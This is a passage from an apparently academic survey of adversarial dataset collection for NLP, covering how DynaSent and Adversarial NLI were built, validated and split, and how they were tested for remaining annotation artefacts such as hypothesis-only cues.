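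Researchers can also lose minority readings through their choice of validators. For DynaSent, Potts, Wu and colleagues dropped workers who very often disagreed with the majority, and kept the five responses from the workers who agreed with others most. They acknowledge in *DynaSent datasheet* (2020) that this "reduces the number of perspectives represented in the responses". They thought the labels became much better, but could not be sure whether the excluded workers had been inattentive, had misunderstood, or had genuinely read the text differently.

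### The verified model error rate

The verified model error rate is the share of all examples written, including failed attempts, that are confirmed model errors. Kiela and colleagues call it the "validated model error rate". Nie and colleagues point out that a lower rate means a better model only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. Kiela and colleagues add that rates for different tasks are not necessarily comparable, because the interfaces and target models differ.

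The verified error rate also depends on the validation rule. In round 1, it would have been about 13% instead of 18.3%, with the same model and writers, if Nie and colleagues had required both of the first two validators to agree. This assumes that the 72% estimated above for the development and test examples holds for all confirmed errors in that round.

The published model error rates for DynaSent conflict. Kiela and colleagues list 19,975 sentiment examples on Dynabench with a verified model error rate of 35.00%, which would mean 6,991 confirmed errors. DynaSent's second round contains the same number of sentences, but Potts and colleagues report that workers fooled the model about 19% of the time, or on roughly 3,800 sentences.

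Neither paper explains the difference. The description Potts and colleagues published with the data lists the model's prediction and the readers' responses for every sentence, but no error rate. According to the datasheet, the dataset includes every sentence that workers wrote for the project, so there is no sign that any were discarded. Potts repeats the 19% figure in the course slides *Supervised sentiment analysis*.

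The treatment of mixed sentiment could change such a count considerably. Most readers judged 3,334 of the sentences to be mixed, a label the model can't predict. But adding all of these to the 19% gives about 35.7%, which still does not match, and none of the documents describes such a count. The NLI figures also conflict, and mixed sentiment can't explain that. Kiela and colleagues give a rate of 33.24% for 170,294 NLI examples, while Nie and colleagues give 9.52% for the first three rounds, which contain 169,265. Even if all of the thousand or so additional examples were confirmed errors, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The cause of these differences is unknown. The 19% is the safer figure to cite for DynaSent because it comes from the paper that documents the collection.

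### Test sets of errors and test sets at chance

After validation, researchers choose which examples to use for testing. Nie and colleagues built the development and test sets of Adversarial NLI entirely from confirmed model errors. BERT, the target in round 1, therefore scores 0.0% on the round 1 test set. The target models for rounds 2 and 3 score 19.3% and 20.4% on the test sets from their own rounds. Their scores are above zero because writers faced one of several copies of the model on each turn, and an example that fooled one copy did not always fool another.

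All of these scores are below the 33% that a model would get by guessing at random. A model scores zero on a three-way test only if something leads it away from the right answer every time. In an all-errors test set, the selection does this. If the target model treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, the test set can include entailed and neutral hypotheses containing "nobody", but it excludes any contradiction that the model labelled correctly because of this word, so the cue now points away from the right answer.

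For DynaSent, Potts and colleagues instead mixed examples the target model got wrong with examples it got right. They chose the mix so that the model performed at chance, with an F1 of 33.3 for each of the three labels.

To compare the designs, take a test set of 180 sentences, 60 for each sentiment label. For each label the target model predicts, the cells below give the number of sentences whose true label is positive, negative and neutral, in that order.

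| Target model's prediction | Errors only | At chance, errors spread evenly | At chance, errors in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 / 30 / 30 | 20 / 20 / 20 | 20 / 40 / 0 |
| Negative | 30 / 0 / 30 | 20 / 20 / 20 | 0 / 20 / 40 |
| Neutral | 30 / 30 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 20 | 40 / 0 / 20 |
| Target model's accuracy | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Best accuracy from knowing only the prediction | 50% | 33% | 67% |

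In the errors-only set, a prediction of "positive" by the target model rules out "positive" as the correct label. Someone who knew only the prediction could pick one of the other two labels and be right half the time. In the second set, all three labels are equally common whatever the target model predicts, so a new model can't gain anything by following or reversing those predictions.

The last column shows that a chance-level score does not guarantee this. The classes are balanced, the target model is right a third of the time and F1 is 33.3 for every label, just as in the even set. But sentences that the model classifies as positive are usually negative, so its prediction still provides a good deal of information about the label. The scores for DynaSent fit either pattern. The released data includes the target model's prediction for each sentence, so anyone can check which pattern holds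 by counting how often each prediction occurs with each label.

Even with equal cells, individual cues can remain unbalanced. Suppose the target model predicts "positive" for sentences containing "great" and for sentences containing "friendly". It could be wrong about every sentence with "great" and right about enough of the others to reach one third accuracy overall. "Great" would then still indicate that the correct label is not positive.

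A new model might exploit a reversed cue in an errors-only test set, but it would first have to learn the reversal. It is unlikely to do so from Adversarial NLI's training sets, because the target model got most of their examples right. Based on the published rates and split sizes, confirmed errors make up roughly 9% of the round 1 training set and 4% of the round 2 set, whereas every test example is a confirmed error. The target's old cues therefore still work most of the time in the training data. A new model that learns them will do badly on the test set, as the designers intended, but how badly depends partly on how closely it resembles the old target.

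The chance-level design also needs fewer successes from the writers. The 180-sentence set would need 120 confirmed errors instead of 180, and the other 60 sentences would come from failed attempts. But validators must also check the failed attempts, which they did for DynaSent but not for Adversarial NLI.

Both designs fix the target model's score in advance, so neither 0% nor 33% measures its ability. The verified model error rate is more informative about the target because it also counts the attempts the model handled correctly.

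### Reserving writers for the test set

Nie and colleagues kept all examples by their reserved writers out of the training data, so that a model could not benefit from learning those writers' habits. They also reported scores on these examples separately, which gives a rough measure of how much learning a writer's habits helps.

| Model and training data | Full Adversarial NLI test set | Reserved writers only |
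|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| BERT, the same plus Adversarial NLI | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| RoBERTa, the same plus FEVER and Adversarial NLI | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| XLNet, the same data as the RoBERTa model above | 55.1% | 52.0% |

Nie and colleagues call the differences between scores on the reserved writers' examples and on the full test set negligible, and conclude that the models do not rely too much on individual writing styles. But the pattern suggests a modest effect. Before training on any Adversarial NLI data, BERT and RoBERTa did equally well on both, so the reserved writers' examples were not simply harder. After training, they did about four points worse on those examples than on the full test set. The full test set includes those examples, so the gap between the reserved writers and the other writers must be somewhat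 larger. It is still probably much smaller than the drop of up to 23 points that Geva and colleagues found in OpenBookQA.

Examples from the reserved writers can't be used to improve the next model. If the reserved group is small, its members' habits will strongly influence the test scores. Reserving writers also doesn't keep out strategies that many people discover independently, such as using "not" to make a contradiction, because the reserved writers will use them too.

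For DynaSent's second round, Potts and colleagues drew the development and test sentences only from prompts that no other sentence shared, to stop a model from benefiting from a near-copy in the training data. They did not list separate writers among their requirements for the test set, but the released data includes an anonymous identifier for each writer, so other researchers could build a test set from writers whose work is not in a model's training data.

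## How the two DynaSent rounds were collected

DynaSent contains 121,634 English sentences. Of these, 101,659 come from Yelp reviews, and crowdworkers wrote the other 19,975. Potts and colleagues used a model called Model 0 to look for review sentences that it had probably misclassified, and asked readers to label them. They then added these sentences to the training data for Model 1, and workers on Dynabench tried to write sentences that Model 1 would misclassify.

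Round 1 therefore involved no adversarial writing. Potts and colleagues wanted to include natural sentences because they expected crowdworkers to reuse a few tricks. Yelp reviewers are also a much larger group than crowdworkers, and they wrote for ordinary reasons. The researchers concede that people who post reviews online are an unusual group too.

### Model 0

Model 0 is RoBERTa-base with an extra layer that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. RoBERTa-base is a smaller version of the model that writers tried to fool in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. Potts and colleagues trained Model 0 on five public datasets, which the table lists along with the data they later used to train Model 1.

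| Training examples | Model 0 | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Reviews (products) | 3,771 | 3,771 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (phrases from film reviews) | 159,274 | 477,822 |
| Yelp reviews | 650,000 | 90,000 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,000,000 | 400,000 |
| DynaSent round 1 | none | 1,024,248 |

Every example in Customer Reviews and IMDB is either positive or negative. The other three public datasets have five-point ratings, so Potts and colleagues treated the lowest two as negative, the middle one as neutral and the highest two as positive. The Yelp and Amazon ratings are the stars that customers gave, while the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) ratings come from readers who rated each phrase. Nine in ten of Model 0's neutral training examples were three-star reviews from Yelp or Amazon.

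Potts and colleagues report an F1 score for each label. The formula is the same as for word overlap, but P (precision) is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of sentences with that label that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the three labels. On the test sets, Model 0 had a macro F1 of 72.2 on SST, 79.7 on Yelp and 76.6 on Amazon. Its F1 ranged from 84.1 to 90.5 for positive and negative, but only from 43.5 to 59.4 for neutral.

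### Finding difficult sentences on Yelp

The round 1 sentences came from 8,021,122 Yelp reviews posted between October 2004 and December 2019. Potts and colleagues drew half of the sample from sentences that Model 0 labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. The reviews already had star ratings, which hinted at what the reviewer thought, so a prediction that clashed with the rating was more likely than usual to be wrong.

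The hint is unreliable because unhappy customers also write positive sentences. For example, a one-star review contains the sentence "Roto-Rooter is always good when you need someone right away." Model 0 gave "positive" a probability of 75%, and all five readers also chose "positive", according to the data published by Potts and colleagues. Readers labeled every sampled sentence so that cases like this could be separated from real errors.

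The procedure resembles adversarial filtering, since a model selects the harder sentences from an existing collection and nobody writes new ones. But Potts and colleagues' training set also includes the sentences that Model 0 got right.

### Five labels for every sentence

Readers on Mechanical Turk earned $0.25 for each batch of ten sentences they labelled. Potts and colleagues told them to choose "positive" or "negative" if a sentence conveyed that kind of evaluation by its author, "no sentiment" (called neutral in the dataset) if it conveyed neither, and "mixed sentiment" if it conveyed both "with no clear overall sentiment".

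Nearly 2,000 people labelled sentences for round 1. Potts and colleagues uploaded the sentences in batches of 3,000 to 5,000 and checked after each batch how often each worker agreed with the majority. They removed anyone who disagreed more than 80% of the time and collected new labels for the sentences that person had rated. They paid for all labels and did not reject anyone's work; a rejection could have damaged the worker's reputation on the site.

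The 80% limit was lenient, because someone who clicked at random among the four options would disagree with the majority about 75% of the time and would often stay in the pool. Some of the cleaning must therefore have happened in the last step, when Potts and colleagues kept the five responses from the workers with the best record of agreement. That step could help only sentences with more than five responses. Over both rounds they collected 808,289 responses and kept 608,170, or 75%. At 2.5 cents each, the full set cost about $20,200 before any platform fees, including about $5,000 for discarded labels.

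A sentence received a final label if at least three of its five readers chose that label. In 47% of round 1 sentences, the final label was positive, negative or neutral and differed from Model 0's prediction. In the course slides, Potts calls these sentences "adversarial examples", although nobody wrote them to fool a model.

The 47% is not Model 0's error rate on Yelp, because half of the sample consisted of suspected errors. Some of the errors also reflect a difference in how Model 0 and the readers used "neutral". Model 0 had labelled at least half of the sampled sentences positive or negative, and any of these that readers found neutral counted as errors. This probably happened often, since 56% of the training sentences with a positive, negative or neutral majority were neutral.

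### Training Model 1 on disagreement

For Model 1, Potts and colleagues cut the Yelp and Amazon training data to 490,000 reviews and left out those with two or four stars to reduce ambiguous examples. They included three copies of SST and two copies of the round 1 data, so that the new sentences made up about half of all training examples.

They also trained on all five responses to each sentence instead of the majority label, repeating the sentence once for each response. Because the model had no "mixed" label, every "mixed" response became two copies, one positive and one negative. If a sentence has *p* positive and *m* mixed responses, the share of its copies labelled positive is

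(*p* + *m*) / (5 + *m*).

For "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", three readers chose mixed and two chose negative. Each mixed vote counts once as positive and once as negative, so the sentence appears eight times in each copy of the data, three times as positive and five times as negative. This trains the model to assign a probability of 37.5% to positive and 62.5% to negative. With majority labels, the sentence would have been unusable because its label would have been mixed, which the model cannot predict.

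Potts and colleagues found that training on all the responses consistently gave slightly better models, which they take as a sign that disagreement between readers is stable and informative. The method gives mixed sentences extra weight, because a sentence that all five readers call mixed appears ten times in the training data, while one that all five call positive appears five times.

| F1 on the test sets | SST | Yelp | Amazon | Round 1 | Round 2 |
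|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0, positive | 89.0 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| Model 0, negative | 84.1 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.1 |
| Model 0, neutral | 43.5 | 59.4 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 |
| **Model 0, macro F1** | 72.2 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Model 1, positive | 88.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 33.3 |
| Model 1, negative | 84.4 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 33.3 |
| Model 1, neutral | 45.2 | 56.6 | 55.4 | 83.5 | 33.3 |
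| **Model 1, macro F1** | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 33.3 |

Macro F1 on round 1 rose from 33.3 to 81.4. Potts and colleagues had chosen the test sentences so that the starting score would be 33.3. Macro F1 fell from 79.7 to 73.1 on Yelp and from 76.6 to 72.5 on Amazon. They regret these drops but consider them an expected result of moving the labels, especially neutral, towards their own definitions.

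That may be one reason, but the change in the Yelp and Amazon training data is another. Model 1 was trained on far fewer reviews from these sites, and none with two or four stars. The test sets still include two-star and four-star reviews, which make up two-fifths of the total if every star rating is equally common, as the class sizes suggest. Model 1 could easily misclassify a mildly positive four-star review as neutral. The scores fit this explanation, since most of the loss was in the positive and negative classes. On Yelp, F1 fell by 9.5 points for negative and only 2.8 for neutral, and on Amazon F1 for neutral rose. Potts and colleagues did not train a model on the reduced mix without the round 1 sentences, which would have separated the two causes.

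### Writing against Model 1

Round 2 ran on Dynabench between September and December 2020. A worker chose a label and had up to ten attempts to write a sentence that people would give that label but Model 1 would not. Workers earned a bonus if readers confirmed that they had succeeded. They had to live in the United States, speak English and have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rating of 98%.

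The comprehension questions included sample attempts to fool the model. If a worker trying to write a negative sentence wrote "They did a great job of making me feel unwanted" and the model labeled it positive, the attempt succeeded. "That was awful!" did not count as a success for a worker trying to write a positive sentence, because the model was right to label it negative. Workers had up to five tries to answer all the questions correctly.

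Workers fooled Model 1 with about 19% of their sentences. Potts and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low rate. Model 1 was hard to fool, so many workers used all ten attempts, and the dataset keeps the failed attempts. Some workers misunderstood the goal and entered sentences that the model handled correctly. Others wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, but readers often labelled these as mixed, so they did not count.

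The label counts support the last explanation. Readers judged 18% of the round 2 training sentences to be mixed, compared with 4% in round 1, so mixed sentences were almost as common as successes. Excluding mixed sentences and those without a majority raises the success rate to about 26%. That is still far below the 47% for round 1, but the comparison means little because the researchers knew Model 0's predictions when they chose the round 1 sentences, while round 2 writers had to find errors by trial.

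Readers labelled the new sentences as before, and nobody labelled a sentence they had written. The table shows training sentences from both rounds, with Model 0's predictions for round 1 and Model 1's for round 2.

| Sentence | Round | Model's prediction | Readers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was very mistaken, it was much more! | 1 | Negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| Probably a little pricey for lunch. | 1 | Neutral | 4 negative, 1 mixed |
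| With Alex, I never got that feeling. | 1 | Positive | 4 neutral, 1 positive |
| However there is a 2 hr seating time limit. | 1 | Positive | 3 negative, 1 mixed, 1 neutral |
| The retail store is closed for now at least. | 2 | Negative | 5 neutral |
| once upon a time the model made a super decision. | 2 | Neutral | 5 positive |
| This concept is really cool in name only. | 2 | Positive | 3 negative, 1 mixed, 1 neutral |
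| The place was somewhat good and not well | 2 | Negative | 4 mixed, 1 negative |
| I bought a new car and met with an accident. | 2 | Negative | 5 negative |

Some of these labels depend on context the readers could not see. The review about Alex probably praised Alex by comparison with someone else, but the feeling is unclear from the sentence alone, so "neutral" is a sensible answer. The label for the car accident is harder to reconcile with the instructions. The writer reports a bad event without evaluating anything, yet all five readers chose negative. A model that strictly followed the written definition could reasonably answer neutral and be marked wrong.

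### With and without a prompt

Potts and colleagues tried two versions of the writing task in small pilots. Workers either wrote sentences from scratch or saw a real Yelp sentence as a prompt, which they could edit. The prompts came from parts of the Yelp collection that round 1 had not used.

One prompt praised a restaurant meal as a good way to "bookend our trip". The worker rearranged the sentence and changed the ending to "book our journey". Model 1 still labelled it positive, with a probability of 68%, and four of five readers agreed, so the attempt to fool the model failed.

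The researchers measured how much people changed the prompts using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They divided it by the length of the longer text. For example, changing "The service was great" to "The service was grating" takes four edits, and the longer sentence has 23 characters, so the normalised distance is 0.17. The distances formed two rough groups, light edits and near-complete rewrites. Almost nobody submitted the prompt unchanged or ignored it entirely. Kiela and colleagues describe the edits as generally substantial, but that description fits only the rewrites.

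Sentences written with a prompt were usually longer than those written without one, and closer in length to the natural sentences of round 1. Longer texts contain more different words, so Potts and colleagues compared vocabulary in samples of equal size. They drew 100 sentences from each condition, took five words from each sentence and counted the distinct words, then repeated this 500 times. The prompted sentences had much larger vocabularies, again closer to those of round 1.

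Some of this similarity arises simply because a lightly edited Yelp sentence keeps most of its length and vocabulary. The measurements show that prompts make the text more natural, but they don't show that a model trained on it will learn fewer shortcuts.

The sentences people wrote without prompts are more direct evidence of an artefact. Many workers found they could fool the model by attributing an opinion to other people and then rejecting it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of the unprompted sentences follow this pattern, and individual workers also repeated tricks of their own. If nearly all sentences that start with "They said it would be" are negative, the next model can learn to predict the label from the opening words and ignore the rest. Counterexamples that end in "and they were right" would weaken the cue, but a worker trying to fool the model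 has no reason to write them unless they fool it too.

The trick does not work on every model or with every wording. In the example code published with the data, Model 0 correctly labels "They said the experience would be amazing, and they were wrong!" as negative.

Potts and colleagues dropped the unprompted version after the pilots. They kept its sentences in the training set, marked so that others can remove them or treat them separately.

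### The splits

| Majority label | Round 1 training | Round 1 development and test, each | Round 2 training | Round 2 development and test, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 21,391 | 1,200 | 6,038 | 240 |
| Negative | 14,021 | 1,200 | 4,579 | 240 |
| Neutral | 45,076 | 1,200 | 2,448 | 240 |
| Mixed | 3,900 | 0 | 3,334 | 0 |
| No majority | 10,071 | 0 | 2,136 | 0 |
| **Total** | 94,459 | 3,600 | 18,535 | 720 |

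The development and test sets of both rounds have equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral sentences, and at least four of five readers agreed on every label. The target model scores at chance on these sets.

In round 1, Potts and colleagues also chose the sentences so that a review's star rating did not predict the label. Otherwise, a model could have scored better by recognising the style of one-star reviews, regardless of what the sentence said. For round 2, they used only prompted sentences, each from a different prompt.

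The training sets are much less balanced. Neutral sentences make up 56% of those with a usable label in round 1 but only 19% in round 2, presumably because people trying to fool a sentiment model mostly write sentences that contain sentiment. The original release includes mixed sentences and those without a majority label. The version distributed through Dynabench omits 19,441 training sentences, including many of those on which readers disagreed, leaving 80,488 for round 1 and 13,065 for round 2.

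The round 2 test set has only 720 sentences, which makes it harder to distinguish models with similar accuracy. At an accuracy of around 70%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.3 percentage points, compared with ±1.5 points for the 3,600 sentences of round 1.

### When a round counts as solved

Potts and colleagues estimated human performance to decide when to start a new round. They shuffled the five responses to each sentence and assigned one to each of five imaginary annotators. They calculated each annotator's F1 against the majority label and averaged the results. The estimate for the test sets was 88.0 in round 1 and 90.0 in round 2. Once a model reaches a comparable score, they consider the round solved and would use that model to collect the next one.

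These estimates mostly reflect how often one of the five readers disagreed with the label. Every test sentence has either four or five votes for its label, so if a share *s* of the sentences has four, the readers' average accuracy is 1 − *s*/5. Accuracy and macro F1 are close when classes are balanced, so an F1 of 88.0 means one reader disagreed on roughly 60% of the round 1 test sentences, and 90.0 means one disagreed on about half of those in round 2. A model that matches the estimate is about as reliable as one reader picked at random, while the majority of five would score 100 because its vote defines the label.

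The researchers call the estimates conservative and suggest that human performance can approach perfection, since 614 of 1,280 workers in round 1 and 116 of 244 in round 2 never disagreed with the final label. But many of these workers may have rated very few sentences. In round 2, the most common number of sentences per validator was one. Someone who agrees with the majority 88% of the time has about an even chance of agreeing on five sentences in a row, so never disagreeing on a handful of sentences is weak evidence of near-perfect judgement.

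### What counts as neutral

Both models did much worse on neutral than on the other labels in the SST, Yelp and Amazon tests, but Model 1 did slightly better on neutral than on the others in round 1. Potts and colleagues thought the older datasets used "neutral" for several things. A customer may give three stars because the visit was unremarkable, the food was good and the service bad, or they could not decide. People who rate phrases on a five-point scale may also choose the middle when they are unsure what the author meant.

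To test this, the researchers had their own readers relabel the SST development set.

| Original SST label | Relabelled positive | Relabelled negative | Relabelled neutral | Relabelled mixed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 |
| Negative | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 |
| Neutral | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 |

The new labels matched 83% of SST's positive sentences and 84% of its negative ones, but only 19% of its neutral ones. Potts and colleagues emphasise that 28% of SST's neutral sentences were relabelled as mixed or had no majority label, but a larger share, 53%, were relabelled as positive or negative. For example, all five readers labelled "Barely gets off the ground." negative. The difference in instructions probably explains much of this. On a five-point scale, a reader can put weak criticism near the middle, but DynaSent's readers had no scale and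 would choose negative even for mild criticism.

The researchers believe the comparison favours their labels. That is hard to dispute for sentences such as "Barely gets off the ground.", but part of the difference comes from two reasonable definitions of neutral. DynaSent's neutral class is more coherent because it excludes mixed feelings and mild opinions, but an application that has to recognise lukewarm reviews would need another label for them.

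The mismatch also limits how well any model can do on both datasets. Suppose a model gave every SST development sentence the label that DynaSent's readers chose. Its neutral F1 against SST's own labels would be about 29 if it never called the mixed and undecided sentences neutral, and about 45 if it always did. On the neutral class of the SST development set, Model 0 scored 45.4 and Model 1 scored 40.0. Scores this low are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can recognise the absence of sentiment.

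### Why fine-tuning Model 0 failed

Potts and colleagues trained Model 1 from the original RoBERTa parameters on all the data together. They also tried fine-tuning Model 0, that is, continuing to train it on the round 1 sentences alone. This needs less computation, but the resulting models were worse, mainly because they scored very low on the neutral class.

They investigated the problem with a method from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019). The method takes a model that does well on one dataset and badly on a harder one, fine-tunes it on a small number of the harder examples, and tests it on both. If it then does well on both, its original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the score on the original dataset falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels follow different distributions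 or because only one has a particular artefact.

Liu and colleagues found examples of each result in NLI. Adding irrelevant negations to hypotheses lowered one model's accuracy, but fine-tuning on 100 examples recovered over 90% of the loss, and the model still did well on the original data. Misspelled words remained difficult after fine-tuning. On a set of arithmetic problems, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the whole gap but reduced accuracy on the original data. The model had hardly learned arithmetic from so few examples. In that set, 35% of hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral, so the model could succeed with a few simple rules.

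Potts and colleagues fine-tuned Model 0 on increasingly large random subsets of round 1. F1 on the round 1 development set rose for all three labels. On the older datasets (SST, Yelp and Amazon), F1 for positive and negative stayed high and slipped only slightly with the larger subsets, but F1 for neutral fell drastically. The researchers attribute this drop mainly to differences in what neutral means across the datasets, and the relabelled SST sentences make that explanation plausible.

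Label imbalance may also have made the problem worse, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Liu and colleagues warn that the method is uninformative if the new examples mostly have one label, because the model may just learn to predict that label. Neutral made up 56% of the usable round 1 sentences but only 21% of Model 0's original training data. However, a model that had begun to label everything neutral would also have misclassified many positive and negative sentences, and the scores on those barely changed.

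Model 1 avoided most of the damage. Its F1 for neutral was 83.5 on round 1 and within three points of Model 0's on each of the older test sets. This may be because it learned more than one meaning of neutral. Whole reviews from Yelp and Amazon look different from single sentences, so a model that trains on both at once can apply a different standard to each. Fine-tuning on round 1 alone includes no examples that would preserve the older standard.

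### Known biases

The most obvious limit is the subject matter. Round 1 consists entirely of Yelp sentences, and most of round 2 started from them. In the datasheet, Potts, Wu and colleagues urge "extreme caution" about assuming that a model trained on DynaSent will work on very different texts, such as medical notes or assessments of employees, and warn that an application built on that assumption could cause harm.

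The people who wrote and labelled the sentences are another source of bias. Potts and colleagues cite research showing that crowdworkers tend to be more educated and more familiar with technology than the general population, and are more often male. A small group of crowdworkers wrote the round 2 sentences, and according to the datasheet, their attitudes and beliefs will have influenced what they wrote. The prompts reduce this influence only when a worker keeps much of the prompt's text.

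The bias from selecting readers is harder to measure. Other researchers can study the disagreement that remains in the released responses, but they can't study the views of people whose responses Potts and colleagues removed before release.

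## Testing the collected data for remaining shortcuts

People who write examples to fool a model can remove only the cues they come across, and they may add new ones, such as DynaSent's repeated sentences about what "they said". Researchers therefore test adversarial datasets for artefacts after collecting them, as they do with ordinary datasets. Most published tests concern Adversarial NLI, because it is easy to test a model on the hypothesis without the premise.

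### Hypothesis-only accuracy on Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and compared it with a RoBERTa model that read both sentences. The three labels are equally common in their test sets, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

| RoBERTa's accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, trained on all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
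| Hypothesis only, trained on all data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on Adversarial NLI | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

("All data" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI. The MNLI figures are for genres seen in training.)

A model that relies only on the cues in SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scores about 38 points above chance on SNLI but no better than chance on Adversarial NLI. Adversarial collection was meant to produce this result, but it was likely anyway, because the Adversarial NLI test sets contain only examples that models trained on SNLI and MNLI got wrong.

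The training sets probably still contain some of the old cues, since the target models classified most of those examples correctly. A model trained only on Adversarial NLI hypotheses scored 47.0% on SNLI and 51.9% on MNLI, so it must have learned something that also works on those datasets. Nie and colleagues suggest that contradictions may contain more negation.

The same model also scored well above chance on the adversarial test sets, where the old cues are useless. It must have learned something else from the adversarial hypotheses, perhaps the writing habits of people trying to fool a model, or general knowledge that makes some hypotheses implausible. It may also have learned some of the content of the passages. The round 1 examples cover only 2,080 passages, with roughly nine examples each, so if a passage appears in both the training and test sets, the training hypotheses can reveal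 facts about it. Putting all the hypotheses about a passage in the same split would prevent this.

Nie and colleagues read the results differently. They describe hypothesis-only performance as poor and ask why the full model is only 2.6 points better in round 2 and 1.6 points better in round 3. They reason that either the training data is bad or the test sets are very hard. To rule out bad training data, they trained a full model on Adversarial NLI alone. It scored about 86% on MNLI, as high as BERT trained on nearly six times as many SNLI and MNLI examples. They conclude that the test sets are so hard that the best models of the time could not beat a hypothesis-only model.

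The MNLI result is good evidence that the training data teaches models to use premises. But on a balanced test set without cues, a hypothesis-only model would score 33%, however hard the examples were. The test sets can be very hard and still contain new cues, and the scores suggest that they are both. The importance of the cues depends on how much of the full model's lead over chance they could explain:

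(hypothesis-only accuracy − 33.3) / (full accuracy − 33.3).

This share is 40% in round 1, 83% in round 2 and 86% in round 3, compared with 64% on SNLI and 47% on MNLI. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell each round, but the full model's accuracy fell faster. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa could have achieved most of its above-chance accuracy without using the premises. The accuracy scores alone don't show that it did, because two models with similar scores may get different examples right.

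Cues in the hypothesis alone are less of a concern for later models. A model that scores 75% on round 2 is nearly 30 points above the hypothesis-only baseline, and most of that lead must come from something other than those cues.

### The same passages with and without a model

The comparison with SNLI and MNLI can't isolate the effect of adversarial writing, because the passages and writers were different too. Wallace and colleagues provide a better controlled comparison. Three groups wrote about the same passages, one with no model to fool, one trying to fool a fixed model, and one trying to fool a model that was retrained.

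The researchers trained a hypothesis-only model on each group's data and tested it on held-out examples from the same group. They also checked for word overlap, a cue that involves both sentences. A model may predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made of the same words, although "The nurse thanked the driver" does not entail "The driver thanked the nurse". They took hypotheses with more than 90% word overlap with the premise and counted how often the label was entailment.

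Their task has only two labels, and the label balance differs between the groups, so the table includes the share of each label in the whole dataset.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the commonest label, "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Difference in points | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Entailment among high-overlap hypotheses | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
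| Entailment among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Difference in points | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Hypothesis-only accuracy was about six points lower when people wrote against a model. Retraining the model did not lower accuracy further, and the 0.4-point difference between the fixed-model and retrained-model groups is well within the sampling error for about 1,000 held-out examples. Part of the six-point drop reflects label balance, since always answering "not entailed" is correct more often on the standard data. After allowing for this, the drop is 3.9 points with a fixed model and 1.8 with a retrained one. The first is about as large as the margin of error and the second is well inside it, so these results are weak evidence that adversarial writing removes hypothesis cues.

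Adjusting for label balance has the opposite effect on the overlap results. The raw share of entailments fell by about seven points from the standard data to the retrained group, but its excess over the share in the whole dataset fell from 12.7 points to 1.9. Retraining does seem to have helped here, although the estimate may be imprecise if few hypotheses overlap so heavily with their premise. The results may differ because reusing the premise's words misleadingly is an easy trick to think of, while countering faint cues in the hypotheses is not.

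Hypothesis-only accuracy near 70% also overstates the problem, because a model can learn facts about a passage from its roughly 700 training examples. For example, it can learn that Michael Faraday's mother was called Margaret without seeing the passage about him.

### Writers' habits

RoBERTa scored four points lower on the reserved writers' examples than on the full Adversarial NLI test set, which suggested that models learn some of the writers' personal habits. Nie and colleagues also trained versions on less adversarial data, and the gap seems to have grown with the amount. With round 1 data alone, RoBERTa scored a point higher on the reserved writers' examples than on the full test set. It scored 2.3 points lower on them after the researchers added round 2, and 4.0 points lower after they added round 3. BERT's gap also grew, from 0.8 to 1.4 and then 4.2 points.

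One would expect this if models were gradually learning the other writers' styles, but the gap could also come from the mix of rounds. Adding the round 3 data raised RoBERTa's score on the round 3 test set by 24 points but its round 2 score by less than five. If the reserved writers wrote relatively few of the round 3 test examples, scores on their part of the test set would rise less, whatever their style. Separate scores for each round would show whether the mix explains the gap.

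### Removing words

Another test removes words that people need. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted every word of one class, such as all nouns, from both sentences. They argue that a model should do badly on the resulting nonsense unless the dataset contains artefacts. They used BERT for MNLI and RoBERTa for Adversarial NLI.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
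|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 83.7 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Nouns missing from the test sentences | 69.8 | 43.7 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
| Nouns missing from the training sentences | 80.7 | 57.6 | 40.3 | 41.0 |

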